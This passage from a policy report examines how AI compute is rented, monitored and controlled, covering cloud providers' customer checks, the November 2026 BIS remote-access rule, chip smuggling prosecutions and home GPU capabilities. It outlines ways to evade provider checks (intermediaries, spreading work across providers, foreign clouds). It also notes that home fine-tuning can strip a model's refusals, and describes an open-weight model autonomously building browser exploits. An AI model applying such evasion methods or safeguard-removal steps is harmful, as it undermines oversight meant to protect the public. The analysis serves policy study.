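Developers turned away by the hyperscalers can try the "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. CoreWeave is by far the largest, with about 850,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. It has cited an outside estimate that it was bigger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If so, those 15 averaged fewer than about 57,000 H100-equivalents each. Epoch AI thinks there are at least dozens of neoclouds, and that they may own most of the Nvidia compute it cannot assign to a named owner.

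Subtraction gives a rough estimate of how much compute these lesser-known owners hold. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents, the hyperscalers have 14.2 million, about 1 million are in China, CoreWeave has 850,000, xAI has 550,000 and Tesla has 120,000. That leaves about 3.3 million. If the highest estimate of smuggling is right and all the smuggled chips came out of this remainder, it falls to about 1.7 million.

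Many of these owners are outside the United States. Nvidia earned 15% of its 2025 data-centre revenue from what it calls "sovereign AI", projects that build up another country's computing capacity, mostly in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain. The US government is still in a strong position, because 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, according to Bogaart and colleagues. But it would need help from allies to put pressure on the smaller cloud providers abroad.

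Rental marketplaces spread supply across still more sellers. On Vast.ai, for example, data centres and individuals list their own machines and set their own prices. Marketplaces add little to the world total, which already counts their data-centre chips under the chips' owners and leaves out gaming cards. But a developer who needs one machine for a weekend may find hundreds of possible suppliers on a marketplace, many of them too small for governments to know about.

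### The size and price of a small training run

Suppose a volunteer group rents 64 H100s for 30 days. Epoch AI gives the H100's rated speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. The rating roughly halves in the 16-bit arithmetic that many small projects train with, to about 990 trillion. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other, so assume that the run achieves 40% of the rated speed, a proportion called utilisation. Thirty days contain 2.592 million seconds, so the total is

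64 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (2.592 × 10⁶) ≈ 6.6 × 10²² operations.

The group is paying for 64 × 720 = 46,080 chip-hours. At $2 an hour, a common price in 2024 and 2025, the bill is about $92,000. The 30% rise takes the price to $2.60 an hour and the bill to about $120,000. Some recent prices are much higher. SpaceX is charging Google $920 million a month for chips equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, or about $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour. At that price the group would pay about $207,000. An estimate of $2 now looks low, although very large contracts are an uncertain guide to what a small customer pays.

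The run is large for a hobby project, but its 64 chips are only 0.0003% of a stock of 20 million, or about one in every 312,000. If the stock has since reached 50 million, the share is closer to 0.0001%.

### How the run compares with legal thresholds

Several governments use training compute to decide which models deserve attention, because it is easier to measure than danger. The table shows how long the same 64 chips would take to reach each threshold and what they would cost at $2.60 an hour.

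| Threshold (operations) | Where it applies | Time on 64 H100s | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | European Commission guidelines of 2025: a sign that a model is "general-purpose" | 46 days | $180,000 |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act: the law presumes "systemic risk" | 13 years | $18 million |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53: a "frontier" model | 125 years | $180 million |

The example run falls just short of the lowest threshold. If the group trained in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation, the same chips would perform about 1.3 × 10²³ operations in the same month and exceed it. Chroma's 105,000 H100 hours come to about 1.5 × 10²³ operations at 16 bits, which is also above the threshold. A volunteer project can therefore reach this first European threshold, but doing so mainly brings paperwork, and the AI Act exempts many free and open-source models from most of it.

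The higher thresholds, which trigger the serious safety duties, are about 150 and 1,500 times the size of the example run. Fine-tuning takes even less compute. Eight H100s working for two days perform about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, or 1/18,000 of the 10²⁵ threshold. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025, set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations for most models but only 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Its drafters evidently thought that a fairly small run could be dangerous if the data were dangerous. A fixed compute threshold also doesn't account for the model a developer started from, and a very capable open-weight model keeps most of its capabilities after a small fine-tuning run.

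### Where concentration gives leverage

Concentration gives leverage over large training runs. Reaching 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes about 32,500 H100s at 40% utilisation, preferably in one place with fast connections between them. That is more than half the average fleet of the 15 neoclouds that rank behind CoreWeave, and customers have usually booked much of a fleet years ahead. If the hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceX all refused, a developer would struggle to find enough chips elsewhere in the West. In the rough formula for leverage, the controllable share and the compliance rate could both be high and the share replaced low, at least for the months that matter to a developer trying to keep up with its rivals.

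The developers who need 32,500 chips are mostly OpenAI, Anthropic and similar companies, which governments can threaten directly. Google, Meta and SpaceX own the chips their laboratories use, so in their case the enabler and the developer are the same company. For diffuse developers, the concentration of compute mainly rules out training a frontier model from scratch, which few of them need to do as long as someone else publishes the weights.

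A group that wants 64 chips is in a much stronger position. If every company named in the subtraction and all the Chinese owners refused it, the remaining owners would still hold about 3.3 million H100-equivalents. If only 1% of those were free at any moment, that would be 33,000 chips, enough for about 500 such runs at once. The group might have to pay more or wait a few weeks, but it could replace close to 100% of the compute it was refused, so the refusals would create almost no leverage. To change that, a government would have to win over nearly all of the smaller clouds, and each one that held out would gain the customers the others had turned away.

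Running a finished model usually takes less compute than training one, and can be enough to do harm. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which Epoch AI gave an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, the published security fixes for the Firefox browser before those fixes had reached users. Working without human input in an offline test environment, the model built attacks that broke into six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. At $2.60 per H100-hour, $1,000 buys about 385 hours, or two days on eight chips. To stop such a customer, a cloud provider would have to notice an order of that size among all its ordinary ones.

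## Cloud providers: customer checks and cut-offs

A cloud provider has to rely on what it can observe to pick a dangerous order out of thousands of ordinary ones. It can observe quite a lot without opening a customer's files, because it has to bill customers and keep its machines running.

### What a provider can see

When someone opens an account, the provider typically gets a name, an email address, payment details and the IP addresses the customer logs in from. Some of this may be false. Customers who spend heavily usually sign a contract and pass a credit check, so providers know their largest customers far better than their smallest.

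Once the customer starts work, the provider records which chips it uses and for how long, for billing. The provider can use these records to calculate the most training the customer could have done. At full rated speed, instead of the 40% assumed earlier, the volunteer group's 64 H100s would perform about 1.6 × 10²³ operations in 30 days. The invoice alone is therefore enough to rule out a frontier model, but not to determine whether the group crossed the European threshold of 10²³, which depends on utilisation. Many providers also monitor how busy the chips are and how much power they draw, to catch faults. A utilisation reading of 40% would lower the estimate to 6.6 × 10²², which is below the threshold.

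Network traffic gives clues about the type of work a customer is running. A fine-tuning job often begins with a large download from a model hub. FLUX.1-schnell's 12 billion parameters, for example, take up about 24 gigabytes at two bytes each. Training on several machines produces heavy, regular traffic between them, because the chips exchange updates to the model after every step. Little goes in or out apart from data and saved copies of the model. A finished model that serves the public exchanges small amounts of data with many users and is busiest when they are awake. Sorting jobs by signs like these is called workload classification.

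*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers can use non-confidential information, most of which they already have, to tell whether a job is large-scale training or inference (running a finished model) and how much compute it has used. The argument is most convincing for large jobs. Eight H100s usually sit in one machine, so the data they exchange never crosses the provider's network, and a fine-tune on that machine can look much like a company processing a backlog of documents overnight. If the customer rents the whole machine and installs its own software, the provider has even fewer measurements to work from.

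A provider can't tell the purpose of the work from any of these signs. Someone who fine-tunes a model to find and repair security flaws uses the same chips in the same pattern as someone who wants to exploit them. To tell the two customers apart, the provider would have to read their data, or ask them what the work is for and trust their answers.

### Securer, record keeper, verifier, enforcer

Heim and colleagues propose four roles for cloud providers in regulating AI. (Robert Trager, one of the colleagues, also co-wrote the 2006 article on deterring terrorism.) They had the most powerful AI systems in mind, so some of the roles apply to small developers better than others do.

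As a securer, the provider protects its data centres and the models in them from theft and sabotage. A group that intends to publish its weights has little for anyone to steal. Account security matters more here, because someone who breaks into another customer's account gets compute under that customer's name, and the provider's records then lead to the wrong person.

As a record keeper, the provider records who used how much compute and gives the government the information the law requires. This could help most with an anonymous developer, since a payment record may connect an online handle to a real name. But the record identifies the account holder, who may not be the developer. Sponsors supplied the chips for both Anthracite models described earlier, so a provider's records might have identified a sponsor but none of the team's 28 members.

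A verifier checks whether customers' statements about their work are true. For instance, a company might tell a regulator that its training run stayed below 10²⁶ operations, and its cloud provider could confirm how many chip-hours the run used. Hobbyists mostly don't have to make such statements, so there is usually nothing to verify.

An enforcer refuses, limits or ends service when a customer breaks the rules. Egan and Heim (2023) argued in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that renting out compute allows more control than selling chips, because a provider can limit the amount of compute and suspend access at any time. A chip seller can do neither once the chips have shipped.

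However, cutting off a training run may do less damage than it seems. Training jobs save their progress regularly in case a machine fails. A group that keeps those saved copies elsewhere can resume with another provider, losing perhaps a few hours of work plus the time it takes to find chips. The cut-off also ends the first provider's record keeping on the group, and it denies the group compute only if the next provider refuses it too, which requires providers to share names or check customers against a common list.

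### Where to set the threshold

Egan and Heim wanted the US government to make cloud providers run know-your-customer checks modelled on those of banks. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers, but only above a threshold of compute. The government would revise the threshold over time so that it covered frontier model development and burdened everyone else as little as possible.

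A government should raise such a threshold as training runs grow if it wants to watch the most advanced developers, but lower it if it worries about a particular capability, such as breaking into software, because reaching a given level of capability takes less and less computing power. Egan and Heim designed their scheme mainly for the frontier, so it would leave out most diffuse developers. Chroma would have had to be more than 600 times larger to reach the main threshold in President Biden's AI order, signed the same month.

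A high threshold also limits the loss of privacy. The few customers above it are mostly companies that the government already knows. Even they may object, because a record of chip-hours can show rivals or officials when a company has begun training a major model. If the government lowered the threshold enough to cover a 64-chip run, providers would have to collect identity documents from many researchers, small businesses and hobbyists. Some of these people have good reasons to stay anonymous, and thieves would find the files valuable. Providers still have to monitor customers below the threshold, because they must add up everyone's use to learn who has crossed it.

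### The unfinished rule of January 2024

The Commerce Department proposed a much broader identity check in January 2024. It would have required American cloud providers and the foreign firms that resell their services to establish whether each customer was American or foreign, verify the identity of the foreign ones, and record their names, addresses, means of payment and internet addresses. The checks would have applied to accounts of any size, including free trials. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with malicious hacking, and the department could have ordered them to refuse particular foreigners or customers from particular countries.

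This proposal came closer to reaching diffuse developers than anything the United States has adopted since. A foreigner renting eight H100s for a weekend would have had to prove their identity. Americans would only have had to show that they were American, so the rule would have revealed little about domestic hobbyists.

The proposal appears never to have become final. In December 2024 The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) still described the checks as "proposed" and suggested the department might update them before the end of the year. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks were based on an older order, which Trump signed in January 2021, so a later administration could probably revive them.

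### Renting a chip is not exporting it

Export law did not fill the gap, because it covers goods, software and technology that cross borders. BIS, the export-control bureau, advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing capacity over a network fell outside its rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could therefore rent them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls such rentals "a path of least resistance" for companies that want to avoid the controls on shipping chips.

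The Remote Access Security Act would change the law to let BIS control foreigners' use of restricted chips over a network much as it controls shipments of the chips. The House of Representatives passed the bill on January 12, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* reports that two Republican and two Democratic senators sponsored the Senate version and that the bill still needed the Senate's approval at that point.

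Providers would need a customer-checking system to comply with the Act, although the Act would not itself set one up. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, expected that they would have to verify customers more thoroughly and keep records of individual transactions.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS then restricted rentals without the Act. Its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if the data centre will rent out a large amount of computing power to companies from certain countries. It doesn't declare renting itself to be an export. BIS announced the rule on November 15, and it took effect on November 19.

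Anyone who exports the chips, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the data centre will serve companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or "Country Group D:5". Group D:5 consists of the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and a seller who deliberately avoids finding out can count as knowing.

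The threshold is 12 million "total processing performance" (TPP). BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s. Operators cannot stay below it simply by dividing a customer's work among their own buildings, because, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, the count covers "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work over a network. The firm suggests that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up the chips.

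The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later starts renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, the owner or operator needs a licence for the change. The rule still applies if the chips are built into a foreign-made server, because the usual exemption for products with a small American component doesn't apply.

BIS requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to check closely who their customers are and whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls those customers, even through another company. In June 2026 guidance, BIS had already told exporters to find out where a buyer's parent company was, as well as the buyer, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

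Systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media companies are exempt. To apply this exemption, someone has to determine what the chips are doing, which is again the problem of workload classification. A recommendation system and a language model may use the same chips, so a data centre would probably need the customer's description as well as its traffic records.

Data centres that were already serving such customers have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence. BIS will consider applications case by case. Those that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions", so BIS is threatening to cut cloud providers off from their own suppliers. This resembles the Treasury's threat to close a foreign bank's dollar accounts, and it should matter most to providers that expect to need several more generations of Nvidia chips.

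Another part of the rule requires a licence for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Companies headquartered in the United States don't need one if the exporter meets reporting requirements. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

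### How companies and governments responded

The quickest measurable response came from the cloud business. By December 5, the research firm SemiAnalysis had tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud deals that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At $2.60 an hour, that sum would rent about 550,000 H100s for a year. The figure is evidence that enablers reacted fast, but it is weaker evidence of how much Chinese developers lost, because some of the delayed deals may go ahead once the data centres have licences. SemiAnalysis also thinks Chinese laboratories may train their models in China and run them in data centres abroad.

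Morrison Foerster thinks the BIS rule makes "contestable" assertions about whether earlier data-centre deals with Chinese companies were legal. If BIS acted on those assertions, providers could face penalties for rentals they had believed to be lawful. They would also find it harder to believe a promise to spare those who comply from now on.

Industry had little chance to object beforehand because BIS issued the rule without the usual notice and comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, two months after the rule took effect. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that BIS had always written its own rules before.

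John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as an important step in closing loopholes (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Singapore's government was more guarded, telling reporters that it did not condone companies using a connection with Singapore to evade other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026). It was also assessing the potential harm from the rule, which could end South-East Asia's data-centre boom (Garekar, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, 2026).

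### What the rule would catch of a small project

Almost nothing that a diffuse developer does comes near 12 million TPP.

| Job | H100s in use | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthracite's fine-tune of Gemma 2 | 8 | 1% |
| The volunteer group's month-long run | 64 | 8% |
| Largest cluster below the threshold | 757 | just under 100% |
| 10²⁶ operations in 90 days | 32,500 | about 43 times the threshold |

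The threshold also measures how much computing power a customer can use at once, rather than its total use. Chroma's 105,000 chip-hours would take less than six days on 757 H100s. At 40% utilisation, the same cluster would take more than a year to reach 10²⁵ operations and over ten years to reach 10²⁶. For a Chinese company renting chips, the threshold is therefore a real obstacle to training a frontier model but not to fine-tuning one.

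The rule also fits diffuse developers poorly because it identifies customers by where they or their parent companies are headquartered, and a diffuse developer has no headquarters. A volunteer project with members in Shenzhen, Lyon and Ohio isn't a Chinese company just because one member is in China. The rule would matter to such a project mainly if a Chinese company sponsored it and rented the chips on its behalf, and then only above the threshold.

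The new licence requirement also doesn't seem to cover cloud services inside the United States. When Nvidia sells chips to a data centre in Virginia, it doesn't export them, and neither does the data centre when it rents them to someone abroad. This gap is large because most of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States, and it is one reason the Remote Access Security Act would still matter.

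The rule may affect small developers indirectly. A data centre that has to identify its Chinese customers will probably ask every business for ownership documents. An informal group has none, so the provider might turn it away or ask one member to open the account in their own name. Asking for a named account holder would reveal one real person behind the project, which the rule was not designed to do.

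### Ways around the checks

Chinese companies have found ways around earlier controls, and some of them would also work for smaller customers. One is to rent through an intermediary. The Chinese speech-recognition company iFlyTek gained access to Nvidia's A100 chips through cloud providers and third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. Ownership checks can expose a front company that the real customer formally owns, but they are much less likely to expose an independent intermediary or a friend with a clean record and a credit card.

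Customers can also spread their work over several providers, none of which can see the total. This slows a large training run, because chips in different places exchange updates slowly, but it has little effect on a collection of small fine-tunes or on running many copies of a finished model. Providers could detect the pattern by pooling their records, but that would create a central file on everyone who rents AI chips.

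Customers can avoid purely American rules by using providers in other countries. The January 2024 proposal depended on the provider's nationality, so a customer who disliked it could have moved to a European cloud. The November rule depends on the chips, so a Malaysian or German data centre with Nvidia chips faces the same licence requirement as one run there by an American company. This greatly increases the share of cloud computing that can be controlled. But BIS still relies on information from firms far outside its reach and on their fear of losing future chips, which is weak for a small operator that bought its chips second-hand and plans to buy no more.

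### The cost to lawful customers and small clouds

Customer checks take a larger share of revenue from smaller providers. If a screening programme costs every provider $500,000 a year, and every chip is rented out all year at $2.60 an hour, a cloud with 100 H100s takes in about $2.3 million and spends 22% of it on screening. The share is 2.2% for a cloud with 1,000 H100s and about 0.003% for a company the size of CoreWeave. Some small clouds would close or stop serving customers who take effort to check.

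The five-country licence makes this worse in South-East Asia, because American-owned companies can avoid it and local ones cannot. The hyperscalers will probably gain business there as a result, which would give Washington a stronger chokepoint and leave local developers with fewer suppliers.

Providers would again find it easiest to drop customers who bring in little money. Renting eight H100s for two days now costs roughly $1,000. If the provider keeps a fifth of that, its $200 profit covers an automatic identity check but not a $500 investigation of who owns the customer.

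Checks that look for dangerous work as well as names would also flag many innocent people. If a provider had 10,000 small customers, ten of them dangerous, a test that flagged 90% of the dangerous customers and 5% of the others would flag nine dangerous customers and about 500 lawful ones. Fewer than 2% of the flags would be correct. If the provider cut off everyone flagged, it would harm more than 50 lawful customers for each dangerous one it stopped. If it reported all the flagged customers to the police, officers would have to investigate about 500 innocent people.

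These measures could also hurt the American industry. The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* says that bills such as the Remote Access Security Act would probably hold back foreign adversaries, but would probably limit AI development in the United States too. Foreign customers who need computing power for years may not want to depend on a supplier that Washington could order to drop them. Many have few alternatives to American chips for now, but as China builds up its own chip industry, more of them will be able to rent from data centres that don't depend on chips BIS can withhold.

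## Chip resellers and the consumer GPU market

Developers who own their chips don't have to pass a cloud provider's checks to use them. Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which include both data-centre chips such as the H100 and gaming cards. Data-centre chips reach buyers through a chain of companies, some of which must check where the chips are going. Gaming cards can do much of a small developer's work, and shops sell them to anyone who can pay.

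### From Nvidia to the buyer

Nvidia often doesn't know first-hand who will use a data-centre chip, because its immediate customer can be a server builder, as Epoch AI points out. A builder such as Super Micro or Dell typically puts eight chips into a machine and sells it to a large customer or a distributor. The distributor supplies resellers, who sell to universities, companies and small cloud providers. When those buyers upgrade, they may sell their old servers to a refurbisher, who resells them.

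American law attaches most of the checking to exports, so the seller's duty depends on where the chip is going.

| Sale | What US export law asks of the seller |
|---|---|
| Nvidia to a server builder in California | No general duty to identify the final user |
| Server builder or distributor to a buyer in Malaysia | A licence in many cases, and checks on the buyer and its owners |
| One company to another inside Malaysia | Much the same, because the rules cover transfers within a foreign country |
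| Reseller to a company in Texas | No general duty to identify the buyer |
| Owner of a used server to a stranger in Texas | No general duty to identify the buyer |

In all five cases, the seller breaks the law if it knows that someone will export the chips illegally. BIS publishes a list of warning signs, such as a buyer who offers to pay cash for an expensive item that companies normally finance. A domestic seller that notices nothing suspicious can take the order.

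Smugglers can buy chips inside the United States and do the exporting themselves. A CBS News investigation found that Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had obtained advanced chips and that some had leased or sold them to firms in South-East Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

### Two prosecutions

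The largest case concerns Super Micro, a Californian server builder. Prosecutors allege that people at the company sold $2.5 billion of servers to an intermediary that couldn't have stored or used so many, and that brokers sent most of them on to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the servers held about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s. In the indictment, prosecutors are firm about a smaller amount, $510 million of servers that they say reached China in April and May 2025.

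In October 2026 Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor linked to Super Micro, pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and to smuggle goods, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Super Micro co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

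Hao Global, a much smaller supplier in Texas, pleaded guilty along with its owner in October 2025. Epoch AI concludes from the plea deal that 1,776 H100s reached China, enough for 27 training runs the size of the volunteer group's, which used 64 chips.

Smugglers often use ordinary-looking companies. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes front companies, relabelled goods and transit points in South-East Asia across five prosecutions. Inspections don't always stop smuggling. Nvidia sent staff to make sure one Chinese broker's $120 million order was properly installed because the order was so large, but Epoch AI still counts the 2,400 chips in it as smuggled.

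Resellers take the risk because the profits are large. One seller in Epoch AI's list handled about 2,000 chips that cost roughly $50 million from the manufacturer and $103 million on the Chinese market, a markup of $53 million. Export law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of a transaction, or $206 million here. With a 25% chance of being fined, the expected fine would be $51.5 million, just under the markup. The real chance is probably lower, since 25% is Epoch AI's middle guess for the share of smuggled compute that investigators and journalists detect at all. Much of the deterrence must therefore come from the threat of up to 20 years in prison, which does little to deter a broker who never leaves China.

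### How many chips get through

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Huang said that Nvidia itself had complied with the export rules.

Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. Its 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because it had to guess how much smuggling has gone undetected. Epoch AI made one estimate from known diversions outside China, adjusting for false allegations and undetected cases, and another from the number of sellers inside China and how much each sells. It then blended the two estimates, which had medians of 530,000 and 700,000.

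Other evidence is roughly consistent with this. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. It called the data "patchy and likely unreliable". Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

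Super Micro and Megaspeed account for 89% of the H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of known cases (252,000 of 282,000). Megaspeed is a Singaporean cloud company whose data centres reportedly hold about 50,000 fewer chips than it imported. Prosecutors haven't proved most of these allegations. If they are broadly right, a few suppliers matter a great deal to China's large laboratories, and pressure on those suppliers could reduce the flow of chips. Small projects need only dozens of chips, however, and journalists found 70 to 100 Chinese sellers, many of whom offer that many at a time. Selling the chips is legal inside China.

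So far, export controls seem to have made chips more expensive for small Chinese buyers but still obtainable. Epoch AI puts black-market prices at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's. A developer in Texas or Lyon can buy an H100 legally and avoid that markup.

### Hardware with no questions asked

An H100 costs around $30,000, so most hobbyists buy something else. The table uses the makers' launch prices, but shops have often charged more, especially since a shortage of memory chips began in late 2025.

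| Hardware | Memory | Speed of reading memory | Launch price |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 gaming card (2020) | 24 GB | 936 GB a second | $1,499 |
| RTX 4090 gaming card (2022) | 24 GB | 1,008 GB a second | $1,599 |
| RTX 5090 gaming card (2025) | 32 GB | 1,792 GB a second | $1,999 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark desktop (2025) | 128 GB, shared | 273 GB a second | $3,999 |
| Apple Mac Studio, M3 Ultra (2025) | Up to 512 GB, shared | 819 GB a second | $9,499 with 512 GB |
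| H100, for comparison | 80 GB | 3,350 GB a second | About $30,000 |

In the two desktop machines, the processor and the graphics chip share one pool of memory, so the graphics chip can use far more memory than a gaming card has. However, it reads that memory more slowly than the best gaming cards read theirs.

Jon Peddie Research, which tracks graphics hardware, counted about 35 million desktop graphics cards shipped in 2024. Most have too little memory for large models. But if sales held at that level for five years and only 1% of the cards had at least 24 gigabytes, there would be about 1.7 million suitable cards in people's homes and offices.

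Many consumer GPUs are resold. Used RTX 3090s typically sold for $700 to $900 in 2025, so two of them, with 48 gigabytes of memory in total, cost less than one new RTX 5090 at its launch price. Cryptocurrency miners sold large numbers of cards after September 2022, when the Ethereum network stopped using mining. Companies retiring old servers also sell data-centre cards such as Nvidia's Tesla P40, a 2016 model with 24 gigabytes that has sold for a few hundred dollars. Workshops in China move the RTX 4090's chip onto new boards with 48 gigabytes, so a modified card can have more memory than the original.

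### What a home machine can run

A model has to fit in memory to run at a useful speed. Its size is the number of parameters times the bytes used for each. At the usual two bytes, Gemma 2 9B and Chroma, which has 8.9 billion parameters, each take about 18 gigabytes, so either fits on an RTX 3090 with some memory left for intermediate calculations.

Quantisation, which means storing each parameter less precisely, lets larger models fit. At four bits per parameter, or half a byte, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model that Anthracite fine-tuned shrinks from 144 gigabytes to 36. It is still too big for any single card in the table except the H100, but it fits across two RTX 3090s. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 with 671 billion parameters, needs about 336 gigabytes at four bits, which only the largest Mac Studio can hold. Quantisation usually reduces accuracy, though often not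 by much at four bits.

Speed depends mainly on how fast the machine reads its memory. To produce each token (a word or part of one), it has to read every parameter that the model uses for that token, so

tokens per second ≤ memory speed ÷ gigabytes read per token.

The 36-gigabyte Qwen model can generate at most about 8 tokens a second on a DGX Spark (273 ÷ 36) and about 23 on the Mac Studio. DeepSeek-R1 is much larger but uses only 37 billion parameters, or about 18.5 gigabytes, for each token, so the Mac can run it at up to about 44 tokens a second. These speeds are fine for one person reading the answers, but not for a public service with thousands of users.

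Home hardware is also less far behind the frontier than one might expect from its price. Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson found in *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (2025) that a single top gaming card could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. They relied on benchmark scores, which can overstate what small models can do. But if the pattern has continued, limits on renting chips delay private access to a given capability only briefly.

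### Fine-tuning is feasible, training from scratch mostly isn't

Ordinary training takes far more memory than running a model. With common methods, the machine stores about 16 bytes for each parameter: the parameter itself, the correction computed from the latest data, and running averages of past corrections. Gemma 2 9B would therefore need 144 gigabytes, which would fill six 24-gigabyte cards and leave no space for the data.

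Hobbyists avoid most of the memory demands of full fine-tuning by freezing the model and training a small set of added parameters. Tim Dettmers and colleagues combined that approach with four-bit storage in *QLoRA* (2023). They fine-tuned a 33-billion-parameter model on one 24-gigabyte consumer card in under 12 hours, and a 65-billion-parameter model on a single 48-gigabyte professional card in 24 hours. In 2024 the research company Answer.AI released software that fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter model on two 24-gigabyte gaming cards. Someone who wants to change a model's style or remove its refusals can often do it at home.

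Training a model from scratch is different because it takes so much arithmetic. An RTX 4090 performs about 165 trillion 16-bit operations a second, a sixth of an H100's rate. One card at 40% utilisation would need about 32 years to complete the volunteer group's run of 6.6 × 10²² operations. Chroma's 105,000 H100 hours would take 630,000 hours on a single 4090, or 72 years, even if memory were no obstacle.

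Adding cards helps only if they can exchange updates quickly. At two bytes per parameter, each exchange for a 9-billion-parameter model is 18 gigabytes. H100s in the same server have dedicated links that move this in a small fraction of a second. RTX 4090s lack those links and need more than half a second through the computer's ordinary slots. Over a home connection that uploads 100 megabits a second, one exchange takes 24 minutes, so the uploads alone would take 167 days in a run with 10,000 exchanges.

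In *DiLoCo* (2023), Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind cut communication 500-fold by having groups of machines train separately and combine their results only occasionally. That would reduce the 167 days to about eight hours. But each participant would still need enough memory to train the whole model, or would need to split it with others over the same slow connections. Volunteers would also need thousands of reliable cards to get near the frontier. For now, the memory and computation required are a bigger obstacle to home-made frontier models than any seller's checks.

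### Checking where a chip is

The main proposal for tightening control of the resale chain is to make chips report their location. In one version, a trusted "landmark" server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most about 100 kilometres away for each millisecond the round trip takes. If the landmark is in Singapore, a reply after 4 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 400 kilometres, while a reply from Shenzhen, 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler could delay the reply, but that would only make the chip look farther away. To make it look closer, they would have to steal its key or tamper with the system.

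A chip that doesn't respond to a ping may be in China, or it may be broken or offline, so someone has to check in person. For this reason CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University, recommends combining pings with physical inspections. It concludes that the system would generate useful leads and raise smugglers' costs at a "feasible but non-trivial" price, but has significant shortcomings that advocates have neglected. It also proposes making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often it is resold.

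In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called one bill's chip-tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, recalled that Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)).

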